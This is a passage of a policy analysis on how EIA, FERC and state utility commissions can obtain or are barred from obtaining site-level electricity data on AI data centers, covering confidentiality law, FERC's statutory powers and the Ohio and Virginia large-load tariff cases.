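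An AI regulator could not obtain a survey answer to check a developer's declaration that a site houses a cluster of a certain size, because "regulatory" use is a nonstatistical purpose. This holds even if the regulator only wants to compare two numbers and has not decided to penalize anyone. A statistical purpose must concern groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations" in them, and the regulator needs to know whose figure it is. EIA could not make the comparison itself and report whether the numbers match, because its own staff must also use the answer "exclusively for statistical purposes".

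The regulator could ask the operator to consent to EIA sharing its answer, or to hand over its own copy of the form. The Act restricts what EIA does with an answer, but the operator may show it to anyone. The regulator could not get EIA to confirm that the copy was genuine unless the operator consented to that too.

**FERC** wants to know whether the grid around the site is reliable. Section 407 of the Department of Energy Organization Act directs federal agencies to give FERC the existing information it needs. But the U.S. Code bars EIA from using section 407, among other sharing provisions, to disclose protected answers in identifiable form for nonstatistical purposes. Under that rule, EIA may not give FERC the site's figure if FERC wants it to decide what equipment the site's owner must install.

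If FERC asked for a regional estimate, EIA could combine the answers and provide a total that revealed no individual site. EIA could also make FERC analysts its "agents" under a written agreement, which would let them work with individual answers under EIA's control. The analysts could estimate regional demand but could not share a site's figure with colleagues who regulate its grid connection.

**The prosecutor** suspects the operator of tax fraud and has subpoenaed its survey answers. The subpoena should fail, because law enforcement is a "nonstatistical purpose" and the 2018 Act makes no exception for subpoenas. Section 12 of the 1974 Act allowed disclosure under a court order, but the 2018 Act bars EIA from using that section to disclose the answers for nonstatistical purposes. EIA could also cite *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a similar law protected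 census address lists from discovery in a lawsuit.

If the prosecutor suspected instead that the operator had lied on the form, EIA could hand over the answer but would not have to. The Act lets an agency give protected answers to law enforcement for prosecution under laws that penalize false statistical information.

The prosecutor's simplest option is to subpoena the electricity bills from the operator or its utility, since the pledge covers only what EIA acquired. The prosecutor may also be able to get the operator's copy of the form. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain copies of census forms that a company had kept. Congress then passed a law protecting companies' copies of census forms, but the 2018 Act has no similar clause.

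### Why EIA can publish power plant data

The Act protects energy data only if an agency collects it under a pledge of confidentiality. EIA makes no such pledge for most of Form EIA-860, its annual survey of power plants, so it can publish the capacity, fuel and location of generators at named plants.

The same number can therefore be public on one form and confidential on another. For example, EIA can publish the 350,400 MWh a year that the campus's gas turbines generate if it collects that figure on its power plant operations survey without a pledge of confidentiality. If the owner repeats the number on Form EIA-872, EIA must protect that answer, even though anyone can look up the figure elsewhere. EIA would also have to check that nobody could work out the campus's total consumption by combining the public turbine data with EIA's new tables.

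EIA decides survey by survey what to protect. In 2018 it applied the earlier version of the Act to 11 surveys, including those of gasoline and diesel prices, according to its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019). The Federal Trade Commission (2001) described an earlier EIA proposal to keep more plant-level information confidential, including certain operating data from fossil-fuel plants. EIA can change what it protects in future surveys, but it cannot withdraw a confidentiality pledge after companies have answered.

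A company that objects to public release of its survey answers can ask the Department of Energy for an exception on grounds such as serious hardship. Green Mountain Energy, an electricity seller, applied for one in August 2000, and the department's *Application for Exception* (2002) is dated nearly two years later. Under the department's rules, applying does not excuse a company from filing the survey form while its application is pending.

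### Candid answers or accountability

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies answer more fully and honestly when nobody can use their answers against them. Even when the law requires a response, an operator worried about regulators could still interpret every unclear question in its own favor, leave difficult items blank or sue to stop the survey. EIA could not audit 1,400 responses closely enough to catch every evasive or incomplete answer, and it would probably need the same companies' cooperation the following year.

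The main argument against confidentiality is that national statistics cannot be used to hold a single company to account. If the operator in the example reported only half of its 700,800 MWh, the error would be about 0.2% of Berkeley Lab's national estimate for 2023. An error that small hardly matters for a national total, but it could conceal half of a large AI cluster. Senators Hawley and Warren wanted to check technology companies' promises to pay for power, and their letter (Office of Senator Warren) recommended making the data public to "establish confidence in EIA's surveys". Under a confidentiality pledge, even the senators could not get a company's answer to check those promises, because the Act preserves Congress's access to data only for statistical purposes.

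Researchers outside the government would also have to keep estimating what individual sites use.

The case for confidentiality is weaker for annual electricity purchases than for PUE or server details. An operator can less easily understate its purchases, because an agency can check them against the utility's bills. Power plant owners have also reported to EIA for decades without a general promise of confidentiality. Server details are more commercially sensitive, and because they are harder to verify, EIA relies more on operators to report them honestly.

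### Designs that allow both

EIA could split the questions between two forms. A short, nonstatistical form would ask for each site's name, address, annual electricity use and peak demand. Form EIA-872 would ask for PUE, cooling and server details under a confidentiality pledge. The Act expressly allows a statistical agency to collect data for nonstatistical purposes if another law authorizes it. The agency must clearly distinguish those data and tell the public how it could use them before it collects them.

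EIA should ask for annual electricity use only on the nonstatistical form. It could still include the answers in its national statistics, and companies would not have to report the same figure twice. The new form would need its own OMB approval, and EIA would have to show that section 13 or section 11 authorized the questions. The form might also provoke a lawsuit from companies that would have accepted a confidential survey. If a court blocked the public form, keeping the two forms separate would limit the effect on Form EIA-872.

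A consent box on Form EIA-872 would be easier to add. It would let operators agree to EIA sharing their answers with a named regulator, subject to the Administrator's approval. Few operators might tick it, judging by the response to ERCOT's similar request in Texas, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree. A law could make consent a condition of some permit or benefit, but a company might then argue that it had not consented freely. The Act requires "informed" consent and does not define the term.

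An AI regulator could also use the statistics without seeing any individual answer. Suppose EIA found that large AI sites typically use 4,800 to 7,000 MWh a year for each megawatt of IT design capacity. The regulator would then expect a site declared at 100 MW to use 480,000 to 700,000 MWh a year. If a utility bill showed 900,000 MWh, the regulator would have good reason to ask whether the site contained more equipment than the developer had declared. The regulator would have to obtain the bill under its own powers.

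Outside researchers could help produce such benchmarks. PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* (2025) describes a procedure that EIA put out for comment in December 2025. The researchers' institution would sign a data access agreement, and each researcher would complete EIA's confidentiality training before seeing the data at EIA's headquarters.

Congress could settle the matter by requiring EIA to publish figures for individual data centers. Under a transitional provision of the 2018 Act, inconsistent laws enacted after 17 December 2002 override the Act. If the signed text of section 2114 requires EIA to publish each site's purchases, EIA could not use a confidentiality pledge to withhold them. If the text requires only separate reporting of sales to data centers, EIA would still have to decide whether to pledge confidentiality.

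## What FERC can demand and where its reach ends

FERC cannot use EIA's protected survey answers to regulate a data center, so it has to collect the data itself under the Federal Power Act of 1935. Its powers under that Act are strongest over companies that own transmission lines or sell power at wholesale, a group that includes most large utilities and six of the regional grid operators. A data center that only buys electricity is not normally in that group.

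### How section 201(b) divides the business

In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Co.* that a state could not regulate the price of power that a local utility sold to a utility in the next state. No federal agency regulated such sales either, and Congress later filled that gap with the Federal Power Act. Section 201(b) of the act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, but excludes "any other sale" and most regulation of power plants and local distribution lines.

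A data center's purchase of electricity for its own use is a retail sale, regardless of the size of the load or the voltage of the line. Even if a utility buys power from a generator at a FERC-regulated price and carries it over FERC-regulated lines to a 500 MW campus, the state commission has authority over the rate the campus pays. In most of Texas, FERC does not regulate ordinary wholesale sales either, because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from neighboring grids.

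A data-center company can bring part of its business under FERC's authority by selling power. If the owner of a campus's gas turbines sells surplus power to the grid, it generally becomes a "public utility", the Act's term for a company that owns or operates facilities FERC regulates. Google's energy subsidiary got FERC's permission to sell wholesale power in 2010. FERC can question such a subsidiary about its sales, but the subsidiary's status doesn't make every data center in the group a public utility.

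### Practices that affect wholesale prices

FERC also regulates practices that affect wholesale rates, and almost anything a large customer does could affect those rates. The Supreme Court set limits on this power in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016). FERC had required grid operators to pay customers for cutting their electricity use at busy times, at the price generators received for producing power. Generators objected that FERC was regulating retail customers.

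The Court upheld the rule 6–2. It held that FERC may regulate a practice that directly affects wholesale rates, even if this greatly affects retail sales. But FERC may not regulate retail sales themselves, however strongly they affect wholesale prices. The Court also noted that FERC had let states bar their retail customers from taking part.

Under this test, FERC could approve a rule requiring a data center to submit hourly meter readings if it wants a grid operator to pay it for cutting demand. The readings would show whether the site had made the cuts it was paid for. FERC could not use the same reasoning to set the site's retail rate.

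FERC also has a good argument for requiring utilities to submit forecasts for individual large customers. PJM pays power plants to be available in future years and bases the amount of capacity it buys partly on demand forecasts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026), a review released by the data-center industry's trade group tied roughly half of a recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centers. A forecast that counts the same planned campus twice would raise the amount of capacity PJM buys and so directly affect a wholesale price. FERC would have a harder time justifying a demand that every retail data center report its past consumption.

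### Five ways for FERC to get information

The Act contains five useful information powers, and they differ in whom FERC can question.

| Section | Data-center operator | Local utility | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304: regular and special reports | Only if it is a public utility | Yes, if it is a public utility | Yes, except ERCOT |
| 307: investigations and subpoenas | Yes, for relevant records | Yes | Yes |
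| 220: wholesale market information | Only if it takes part in the market | For its wholesale business | Yes, for markets FERC regulates |
| 215: reliability | If it counts as a user of the high-voltage grid | If it uses, owns or operates that grid | Yes, including ERCOT |
| 311: inquiries to inform legislation | Probably, for records of power it buys or generates | Yes, including city-owned utilities | Yes, including ERCOT |

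Section 304 lets FERC require public utilities to file annual, periodic and special reports under oath. The reports can cover the "distribution, delivery, use, and sale" of electricity, as long as FERC needs the information to administer the Act. That wording is broad enough to include sales to a named data center, even though a state regulates the price. City-owned utilities and many cooperatives are exempt because they do not count as public utilities for this purpose.

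FERC already collects some retail figures through Form No. 1, the annual report for large utilities. Each company lists the electricity sold, the revenue and the average number of customers under each retail rate schedule. The form is public, so if a utility creates a rate schedule for very large customers and only one data center uses it, anyone can find that site's annual purchases and average price. Researchers looking for facility-level data should check these entries before asking an agency to start a new survey.

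**Section 307** is the strongest of the five against an operator. It lets FERC investigate possible violations of the Act, gather facts for writing rules, and obtain information about wholesale sales and interstate transmission. FERC's officers can subpoena any relevant contracts and records, even from a company that is not a public utility. If FERC suspected a utility of giving one data center better transmission service than its competitors, it could subpoena the data center's application, contract and meter readings. A federal court can enforce the subpoena, as it can EIA's.

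Records that FERC subpoenas must relate to its investigation. A subpoena is also poorly suited to collecting data every year, since FERC would need a continuing investigation to justify each request. FERC would usually need OMB clearance to ask ten or more companies identical questions.

**Section 220** lets FERC obtain information about the price and availability of wholesale power and transmission from "any market participant". In 2012, FERC used this authority to require quarterly reports from large city-owned utilities and cooperatives. An ordinary data center has a retail contract and does not take part in the wholesale market. A technology company's trading subsidiary does, but its reports would show the power it sold at wholesale, not how much a particular data center used.

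Section 215 applies to all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid, including those in ERCOT. FERC's regulations require them to provide information needed to carry out the section. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit under FERC's supervision, writes and enforces the reliability standards. The Act does not define "user". A campus that takes 300 MW directly from a transmission line easily qualifies, but a 5 MW data center on a local distribution line might not.

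NERC has so far relied mainly on the companies in its registry for information. Adding data-center operators to the registry would let NERC question them directly. Nixon Peabody's *data center siting strategies* (2026) describes an alert of 4 May 2026 in which NERC required registered companies to act on the risks from computing loads. Unregistered data centers had no duty to respond. 商傳媒 reports that NERC has since filed a proposed standard with FERC for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at more than 100 kilovolts. Such standards are more likely to produce data on how a site reacts to voltage dips than on its annual consumption.

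Violating section 215 or 220 can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, before inflation adjustments, compared with $13,273 for refusing to report to EIA. The Act originally set the penalty at $1,000 for a public utility that willfully fails to file a report under section 304, though FERC can also ask a court to order the utility to comply.

### Inquiries beyond FERC's jurisdiction

Section 311 is unusual because it covers the generation, transmission, distribution and sale of electricity "whether or not otherwise subject to the jurisdiction of the Commission". It requires FERC to gather information on capacity, output and ownership, and on the contracts under which utilities serve commercial and industrial customers. It therefore covers a utility's contract with a data center, as well as a gas plant that supplies only one campus, even if no power leaves the site.

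FERC can conduct a section 311 inquiry only to inform recommendations for legislation, and it must report the results to Congress. It could study how utilities contract with data centers and use the findings to propose a reporting law. It could not use section 311 to set a retail rate or penalize a developer for misreporting its number of chips. The section also does not list electricity consumption as a subject of inquiry. FERC could reasonably ask how much electricity a utility sold to a site, but would have more trouble asking the operator how it divided that electricity between training and other work.

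The 1977 law that created FERC listed the older powers that the new agency could use. The list includes section 307 but omits sections 304 and 311. Powers that Congress did not assign to FERC generally went to the Secretary of Energy, who can delegate them. FERC's long use of section 304 suggests that it can use powers missing from the list, but a company facing a broad section 311 inquiry would have good reason to ask FERC to show its delegation. The safest arrangement would be for the Secretary to authorize the inquiry expressly.

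### The Energy Secretary's directive and the states' objection

On 23 October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider rules for connecting customers with loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. According to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, he used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets him propose rules but leaves the decision to FERC's commissioners. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments.

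State regulators objected that connecting a retail customer is part of serving it. A state commission decides which utility may serve a campus and on what terms, so federal control over the connection could let FERC decide whether a retail sale takes place. The argument for federal rules is that the campus may connect to a transmission line and require new equipment hundreds of miles away. Section 201(b) gives FERC authority over that line even if the customer buys at retail.

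On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it oversees to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones, instead of issuing the general rule the Secretary had proposed. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe FERC's response as less than the administration wanted, though it kept the grid operators on a "short leash".

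In the PJM order, FERC asserted exclusive authority over how transmission owners study requests for transmission service "on behalf of large loads", according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*. The customer making the request is usually a utility or another electricity supplier, so FERC could regulate the study without claiming authority over the data center's retail purchase. FERC declined to decide how far its jurisdiction extends over other aspects of adding large loads. Mondaq's *FERC Directs New York Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* describes the same reasoning in the New York order.

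FERC can now say that it has left retail service to the states, but a data center may be unable to get that service until the transmission study is complete. Under the 2016 Supreme Court decision, this effect on retail service does not by itself make the study rules unlawful. The rules would be harder to defend if FERC used the study to decide which retail customers deserved power.

FERC applied that limit in October when it rejected PJM's rules for cutting off large customers. According to Howland, the rules targeted customers without matching new generation, and FERC said they also appeared discriminatory.

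### What site data the decision produces

The June orders require grid operators to address several processes that cannot work without information about individual sites, but they do not require utilities to send FERC each data center's electricity use. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* lists these processes as applications and studies, cost allocation, generation beside data centers, service for flexible customers, and studies of power plants that serve nearby loads.

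The transmission provider needs the site's location, expected maximum demand and the date it will start drawing power to study a request. FERC pressed PJM to be more open about who pays for upgrades and pressed for a standard agreement making large customers bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need. A signed agreement would link a dollar amount and a number of megawatts to an identified project, although the named company might be a subsidiary.

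PJM's Large Load Registry is the most direct source so far, and FERC can demand its entries because PJM is a public utility. Shortly before FERC approved the registry, the Department of Energy argued for continuous tracking of whether projects enter service, shrink or disappear (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Such tracking would help separate real demand from speculative applications, but it would not show a working site's annual electricity use unless PJM also collected meter readings.

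Rules for data centers beside power plants may produce better measurements of the power they take from the grid. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer these data centers three new services if they were willing to limit that power. A grid operator can enforce the limit only by measuring what the data centers take. In April 2026, FERC also accepted a rule requiring power plant developers who plan to serve a neighboring customer to state how much of their capacity they want to connect to the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*.

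The PJM changes also restrict "netting", in which on-site generation reduces the demand used to calculate transmission charges. With netting, a campus that uses 200 MW and generates 120 MW itself would be charged based on the 80 MW it takes from the grid. Without netting, the utility would need to know the full 200 MW. The new restriction, which has a 50 MW threshold, could therefore reveal consumption that the utility's billing meter misses.

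National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes an exception FERC made in June for certain plants that produce both heat and power, if the customer's demand stops whenever the plant does. Few data centers are likely to qualify, because most install backup power so they can keep running.

*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the grid operators filed their proposed rules on 16 November 2026. PJM proposed studying new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. These were only proposals, so anyone seeking site data should ask FERC to specify which fields utilities must submit, how often they must update them and whether actual demand must replace the original forecast. A registry that keeps only the figure from the application would still list a campus at 300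 MW even if the developer had filled only a third of it.

### What section 2107 adds

Section 2107 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act deals with the cost of serving data centers, and its federal half covers transmission charges. Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* reports that FERC has 90 days from the Act's signing to revise its pricing policy and publish a proposed rule. That deadline is 3 March 2027. FERC must issue a final rule within a year of publishing the proposal.

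Data centers will have to pay a share of the existing transmission system as well as the extra costs they create. According to Legal 500, the September text applied these charges to a "computational load site" of any size that connects to the high-voltage grid, even if a utility buys the transmission service for it. Under such a rule, a utility that buys transmission for a million customers would have to identify any such site among them, measure or estimate its demand, and calculate what new equipment it required.

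Suppose a utility needs to collect $500 million a year for its transmission system, and a data center pays $20 million of that for a line built to serve it. The utility would collect the other $480 million from everyone else. State regulators and other customers would want to see how the utility calculated the $20 million, which would depend on the site's expected demand.

The other half adds a section 228 to the Federal Power Act for retail service. It stops utilities from passing the extra cost of serving a new data center to other customers and requires them to obtain financial security from the data center's owner or operator before starting work. The September text set the threshold at 20 MW, counting several sites together if one company owned or controlled them. Three 8 MW data centers with the same parent company would meet it. A utility applying that test would have to find out who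 owns or controls each site, so its records would be much more useful for finding a developer's clusters.

As these accounts describe them, neither half creates a regular federal report on each site's consumption. Utilities will hold the cost calculations, contracts and financial guarantees, and many will file them with state commissions. FERC will see some of this information when utilities justify their transmission rates. Its proposed rule could require more, for example by making utilities list the annual peak demand and energy use on which they base each data center's charge. The public comment period on that rule will be the best opportunity to request a standard format.

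Section 228 could also widen FERC's use of subpoenas. Section 307 lets FERC investigate violations of any part of the Federal Power Act, and Congress has now put a rule about retail costs into that Act. FERC might therefore argue that it can examine a utility's data-center contract to see whether other customers are paying too much. A state could reply that Congress left retail rates to state commissions and that FERC would be taking over their work. The outcome will depend largely on the signed wording on enforcement.

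Congress has left the states considerable power over service to these customers. Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), which covers the Senate-passed text, explains that states may require a data center to obtain new generation or accept limits on its grid use. States may therefore impose conditions similar to those FERC would not let PJM impose.

### Challenges in court and in Congress

Under section 313 of the Federal Power Act, a company or state that wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it, usually within 30 days. It then has 60 days from FERC's answer to petition a federal appeals court. For the parts of the December 2025 PJM order that FERC upheld on 18 June 2026, the deadline was 17 August, so a court ruling on a petition filed that summer is unlikely before 2027.

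The June orders to the six grid operators are harder to challenge because their findings are preliminary, and an appeals court would normally wait until FERC has ruled on the November filings. The October rejection of PJM's plan is a final decision on that plan. A party that waited until the last possible day to ask FERC to reconsider it could have until February 2027 to go to court.

*Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret section 201(b) themselves. This does not necessarily weaken the 2016 decision on payments to customers who cut demand, because the Supreme Court found FERC's authority clear and did not rely on deference to the agency. But that case involved customers who had chosen to join a wholesale market. A data center that wants only retail service has not made that choice, and a state could use this difference to resist federal reporting duties imposed directly on the data center.

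Members of Congress have proposed expanding FERC's authority. One bill includes a finding that FERC can already require grid operators to manage queues of data centers waiting for power, based on its authority over rates and reliability. The bill has not passed, so the finding has no legal force. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would go much further and give FERC "the sole authority" over retail rates for data centers above 50 MW, Broadband Breakfast reports. FERC would then need each site's consumption and costs to set rates, and states would have much less reason to collect that data.

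## What state utility commissions can learn from large-load tariff cases

State utility commissions regulate retail electricity sales, which FERC cannot, so they are the regulators most directly involved in setting what data centers pay for electricity. Several have recently held formal cases on large-load tariffs, in which utilities have explained how much power data centers want and how firmly they have committed to it. The public mostly sees totals, since figures for individual sites tend to stay in the utility's files or in sealed exhibits. A commission can usually see those figures if it asks.

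### Power over the utility, but not over its customer

A utility usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area, and in return a commission approves its rates. The commission needs to see the utility's costs to judge those rates, so state laws generally let it inspect the utility's records. Section 56-36 of the Virginia Code lets the state's commission examine utilities' books and require special reports. Section 4905.06 of the Ohio Revised Code gives the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) a general power to supervise and examine utilities. A data center's bills, meter readings and service contract are all utility records, so commission staff can normally ask for them without the data center's permission.

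A commission can also make a utility produce new analysis. In October 2024, Virginia's commission ordered Dominion Energy to submit versions of its long-term plan that excluded growth in data-center demand, and Dominion filed them a month later (Virginia State Corporation Commission, 2025). Comparing these versions with the ordinary plan shows how much of the utility's spending depends on data centers.

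The powers that commissions use in tariff cases apply only to utilities. In its July 2025 order on AEP Ohio's data-center tariff (attached to a Florida filing by Walmart, 2025), the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) based its authority on AEP Ohio's status as a "public utility" under state law. Google and Amazon took part in the case, but buying electricity does not make a company a public utility, so the PUCO could not use its power over AEP Ohio to inspect Google's submeter logs. AEP Ohio's own books would not show a site's power usage effectiveness or number of chips either.

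A commission has indirect power over customers through the terms of service it approves. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a developer that wants a new connection must give the site's location, its final load and how quickly that load will grow, and must show that it owns, leases or has an option on the land. A developer that refuses cannot get the engineering study it needs before signing a contract. A commission could also require annual reports of on-site generation, as long as it could connect the requirement to the cost or reliability of service, but it would struggle to justify asking which AI models a site trains.

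### What appears at each step of a tariff case

The utility opens the case by proposing a tariff and submitting supporting testimony, most of which is public. AEP Ohio's May 2024 application reported that more than 50 customers had requested over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites, an average of about 330 MW per site. It also gave load factors above 95% for many data centers, higher than the 55% and 80% used in earlier examples. The PUCO's order repeats the totals but does not break them down by customer.

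**Intervention.** Companies and consumer advocates with a stake in the outcome then apply to become parties, which lets them question witnesses and appeal. The PUCO admitted Google, Microsoft, Amazon's data-center subsidiary and Meta's subsidiary Sidecat. Joining is a risk for a data-center company because other parties can then send it questions. In Ohio these companies volunteered more about their investments than about their electricity demand. Amazon's subsidiary testified that it had developed data centers in Franklin, Licking and Union counties and that its parent had invested $10.3 billion in the state between 2015 and 2023. Google said it had invested over $6.7 billion in central Ohio since 2019. A company can limit its exposure by letting a trade association take part instead. One such association, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association Energy Group, persuaded the PUCO to seal information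 about its membership.

During discovery, the parties send each other written questions and requests for documents. This is the best time to ask a utility for a list of large sites with each one's contracted capacity, peak demand and annual use. The answers go to the parties, and the public sees only what someone later files. To get confidential answers, a party usually has to sign a protective agreement that limits which of its staff and consultants may read them. Parties must also complain promptly about missing answers. The manufacturers' group argued in its brief that AEP Ohio had withheld information about its transmission system, and the PUCO replied that the group should have raised the matter with the judges during discovery.

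**Confidential exhibits.** To use a confidential figure, a party files a public version of the exhibit with the figure blacked out, files a sealed version with the commission, and asks for a protective order. The Ohio Blockchain Council, a cryptocurrency trade group, obtained an order for emails between its witness and AEP Ohio staff that contained sensitive information about a member. The manufacturers' group obtained another for its expert's calculations. The PUCO's protection expires on 9 July 2027 unless a party asks to extend it at least 45 days earlier, by 25 May. After it expires, the PUCO may release the material without warning, so researchers should check the docket that July.

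At the hearing, witnesses answer questions under oath, and the judge usually clears the room and seals the transcript when questions involve confidential figures. A party should have its data before the hearing begins. When the manufacturers' lawyer asked AEP Ohio's transmission witness whether his models included particular power plants, the witness could not say without checking them, and the judge stopped the questions.

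A commission must explain its decision publicly, so its order normally contains the totals that support its reasoning. For example, the PUCO relied on evidence that AEP Ohio's network could not reliably serve more than the 4,400 MW that data centers and other customers had contracted for before March 2023. The utility stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio that month.

After a commission issues its order in a large-load tariff case, the utility files its final tariff and any reports the commission has required. Some of these reports go only to commission staff and never appear in the public docket. Regular reports are the only part of a tariff case that can show a site's electricity use year after year. Before the commission writes its order, anyone who wants these reports should propose their contents and who may read them.

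### Ohio and Virginia compared

The PUCO considered two settlements. The data-center companies and their allies supported a tariff for every type of customer above 50 MW, while AEP Ohio, the PUCO's staff and consumer advocates supported one for data centers above 25 MW. The PUCO adopted the second, with changes. The Virginia State Corporation Commission decided its case as part of a review of all Dominion's rates, and its *Final Order* (2025) of 25 November created a customer class called GS-5.

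| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | New or expanded data-center load above 25 MW | Any customer using 25 MW or more on one contiguous site, with a load factor of at least 75% |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of growth |
| Minimum charges | Based on 60 to 85% of contracted capacity | Based on 85% of contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and 60% for generation |
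| Figures made public | Total requests and signed contracts | The utility's rate of return on the whole class |
| Figures kept from the public | Emails about one company, an expert's calculations and details of an association's members | No customer's load or price appears in the order |
| Continuing reports | The order requires none on data-center load | Annual totals to commission staff |

### AEP Ohio's contracts and totals

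The minimum charge in Ohio can make a site look busier than it is. For contracts above 75 MW, AEP Ohio bills for at least 57.5 MW plus all the capacity above 75 MW, up to a limit of 85% of the total. A site with a 100 MW contract therefore pays for at least:

57.5 MW + 25 MW = 82.5 MW

Even if the site never draws more than 60 MW, its bill still shows 82.5 MW. A commission that wants to know actual use should ask for metered demand and energy instead of billed demand.

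Other terms require AEP Ohio to collect facts that would help someone trace a company's sites. It must combine new loads under common ownership when it calculates the minimum charge, so it needs to know who owns each one. With the PUCO's approval, it can suspend service to a site that exceeds its contracted capacity by more than 1 MW, so it has a reason to watch each site's peak demand. If a customer's own generators reduce the power it takes from the grid, the site must have equipment that can instantly cut an equal amount of load. To check that the equipment can cut enough, AEP Ohio will need to know roughly how much power the generators produce.

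None of this is public for individual sites. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that AEP Ohio did send the PUCO new totals in a letter on 12 February 2026. Once developers had to pay for a study, requests fell from over 30,000 MW to 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites, and developers signed contracts for only 5,642 MW.

The fall shows how poor a guide an application can be. In September 2025 AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP (2025), gave PJM a forecast based on the requests for studies:

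13.0 GW × 85% = 11.1 GW

Applying the same 85% to the contracts that developers later signed gives about 4.8 GW, less than half as much. A signed contract is better evidence than an application, but it shows the capacity a developer has reserved, and only meter readings show how much of that capacity the site uses.

The February total also leaves out older contracts. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page, data centers that already had service or a contract are exempt from the new terms, although a pending rate case could change that. Including those contracts, AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 MW of projects by 2035, radio station WOWO reports. Peak demand from all its Ohio customers has recently been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW.

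### Dominion's new class in Virginia

The most revealing public figures in the Virginia case are Dominion's returns on serving its largest customers. In 2024, Dominion earned 6.28% on the equipment used to serve the customers who will form the GS-5 class, and 3.01% on the transmission part of that equipment. These were the lowest returns from any class except outdoor lighting. Dominion earned 20.75% and 22.41%, respectively, from the other customers in the large-customer class that GS-5 will split from. These averages suggest that the biggest sites contributed much less toward their costs than other large customers did, but they cannot show whether this was true of every site.

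Totals for GS-5 will not include every large data center. They would omit the site described earlier that runs large jobs in bursts, because its load factor is 55% and GS-5 requires at least 75%. Unlike AEP Ohio, Dominion will not combine a customer's separate sites when it applies the minimum charges, so its records are less likely to show which sites have the same owner.

From January 2027, new customers in the class will have to post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, with reductions of up to 70% for good credit. A 100 MW site would have to post between $45 million and $150 million. Anyone who knew the amount and the discount could calculate the site's contracted demand, which gives a company a reason to keep even its collateral secret.

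The commission ordered Dominion to file several recurring reports. Each year Dominion must tell commission staff the total load of customers on two rate schedules, MBR and SCR, that charge wholesale market prices for generation and often serve data centers. Only customers who are party to a particular contract can use SCR, so that total may cover very few companies. Dominion must also report the total contracted capacity that customers give up or pass to others each year. The commission has not decided whether this report will be confidential.

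The commission also rejected Dominion's full forecast of its spending on data centers in 2026 and 2027. It accepted a version based on signed service contracts and on construction agreements that customers had signed or were about to sign. Other commissions could ask for the same evidence, with each contract listed by site, before they approve spending on new power lines.

Cases about power lines can add local detail. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* of 10 June 2025, on transmission equipment for a data center in Stafford County, refers to the company only as "Customer". But a reader who knows the county and the route of the line could probably identify the site from local planning records.

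### A 2026 case on default supply

Ohio customers can choose who supplies their electricity, and AEP Ohio buys power at auction for those who do not. A large data center that moved in and out of this default service could raise the price for everyone else. The PUCO left this problem out of its 2025 order and decided that it needed a separate case.

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) took up the cost of default supply for data centers in 2026, in case 26-113-EL-ATA. In announcing its decision, the PUCO said that the cost of serving a data center would no longer affect other customers on AEP Ohio's default rate. To separate these costs, AEP Ohio will have to measure or estimate how much default supply its data centers use. If only one or two data centers take that service, the total will be close to a figure for a single site. The compliance filings in this docket are therefore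 worth checking for both a total and the number of customers it covers.

More large-load tariff cases will follow. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes large-load tariffs under development in many states, along with other measures against speculative projects.

### Special contracts

Some large customers negotiate special contracts instead of accepting a tariff. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) defines these as agreements with rates that differ from the standard rates a commission has approved. A special contract may be a utility's clearest record of a single site, because it can set out the site's capacity, growth schedule, price and minimum payment in one document.

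How closely a commission examines these contracts depends on the state. Some commissions ask whether the customer will cover the costs it causes. Kansas lets its commission approve a contract that fails this test if the contract is in the state's interest. As of 2024, Mississippi did not require commission approval for a utility's contract with a data center. Latham & Watkins reports that Harvard Law School researchers reviewed cases in 40 states and found that commissions often approved special contracts with little analysis. A commission that doesn't have to approve a contract may still be able to request it from the utility, but it has less reason to do so.

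Utilities often redact both the price and the quantity, because anyone who knows the total payment and one of the two can calculate the other. For example, a yearly energy payment of $42 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour means that the site uses 700,000 MWh a year. Utilities also don't want future customers to see how low a price they have accepted. That second reason doesn't apply when a data center pays a published tariff rate, so the quantity is the main thing left to protect. In Ohio, the data-center companies themselves proposed that AEP Ohio post its standard contracts and application forms online, which would have shown the terms every customer faced without revealing how much power any of them bought.

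### The dispute over secrecy

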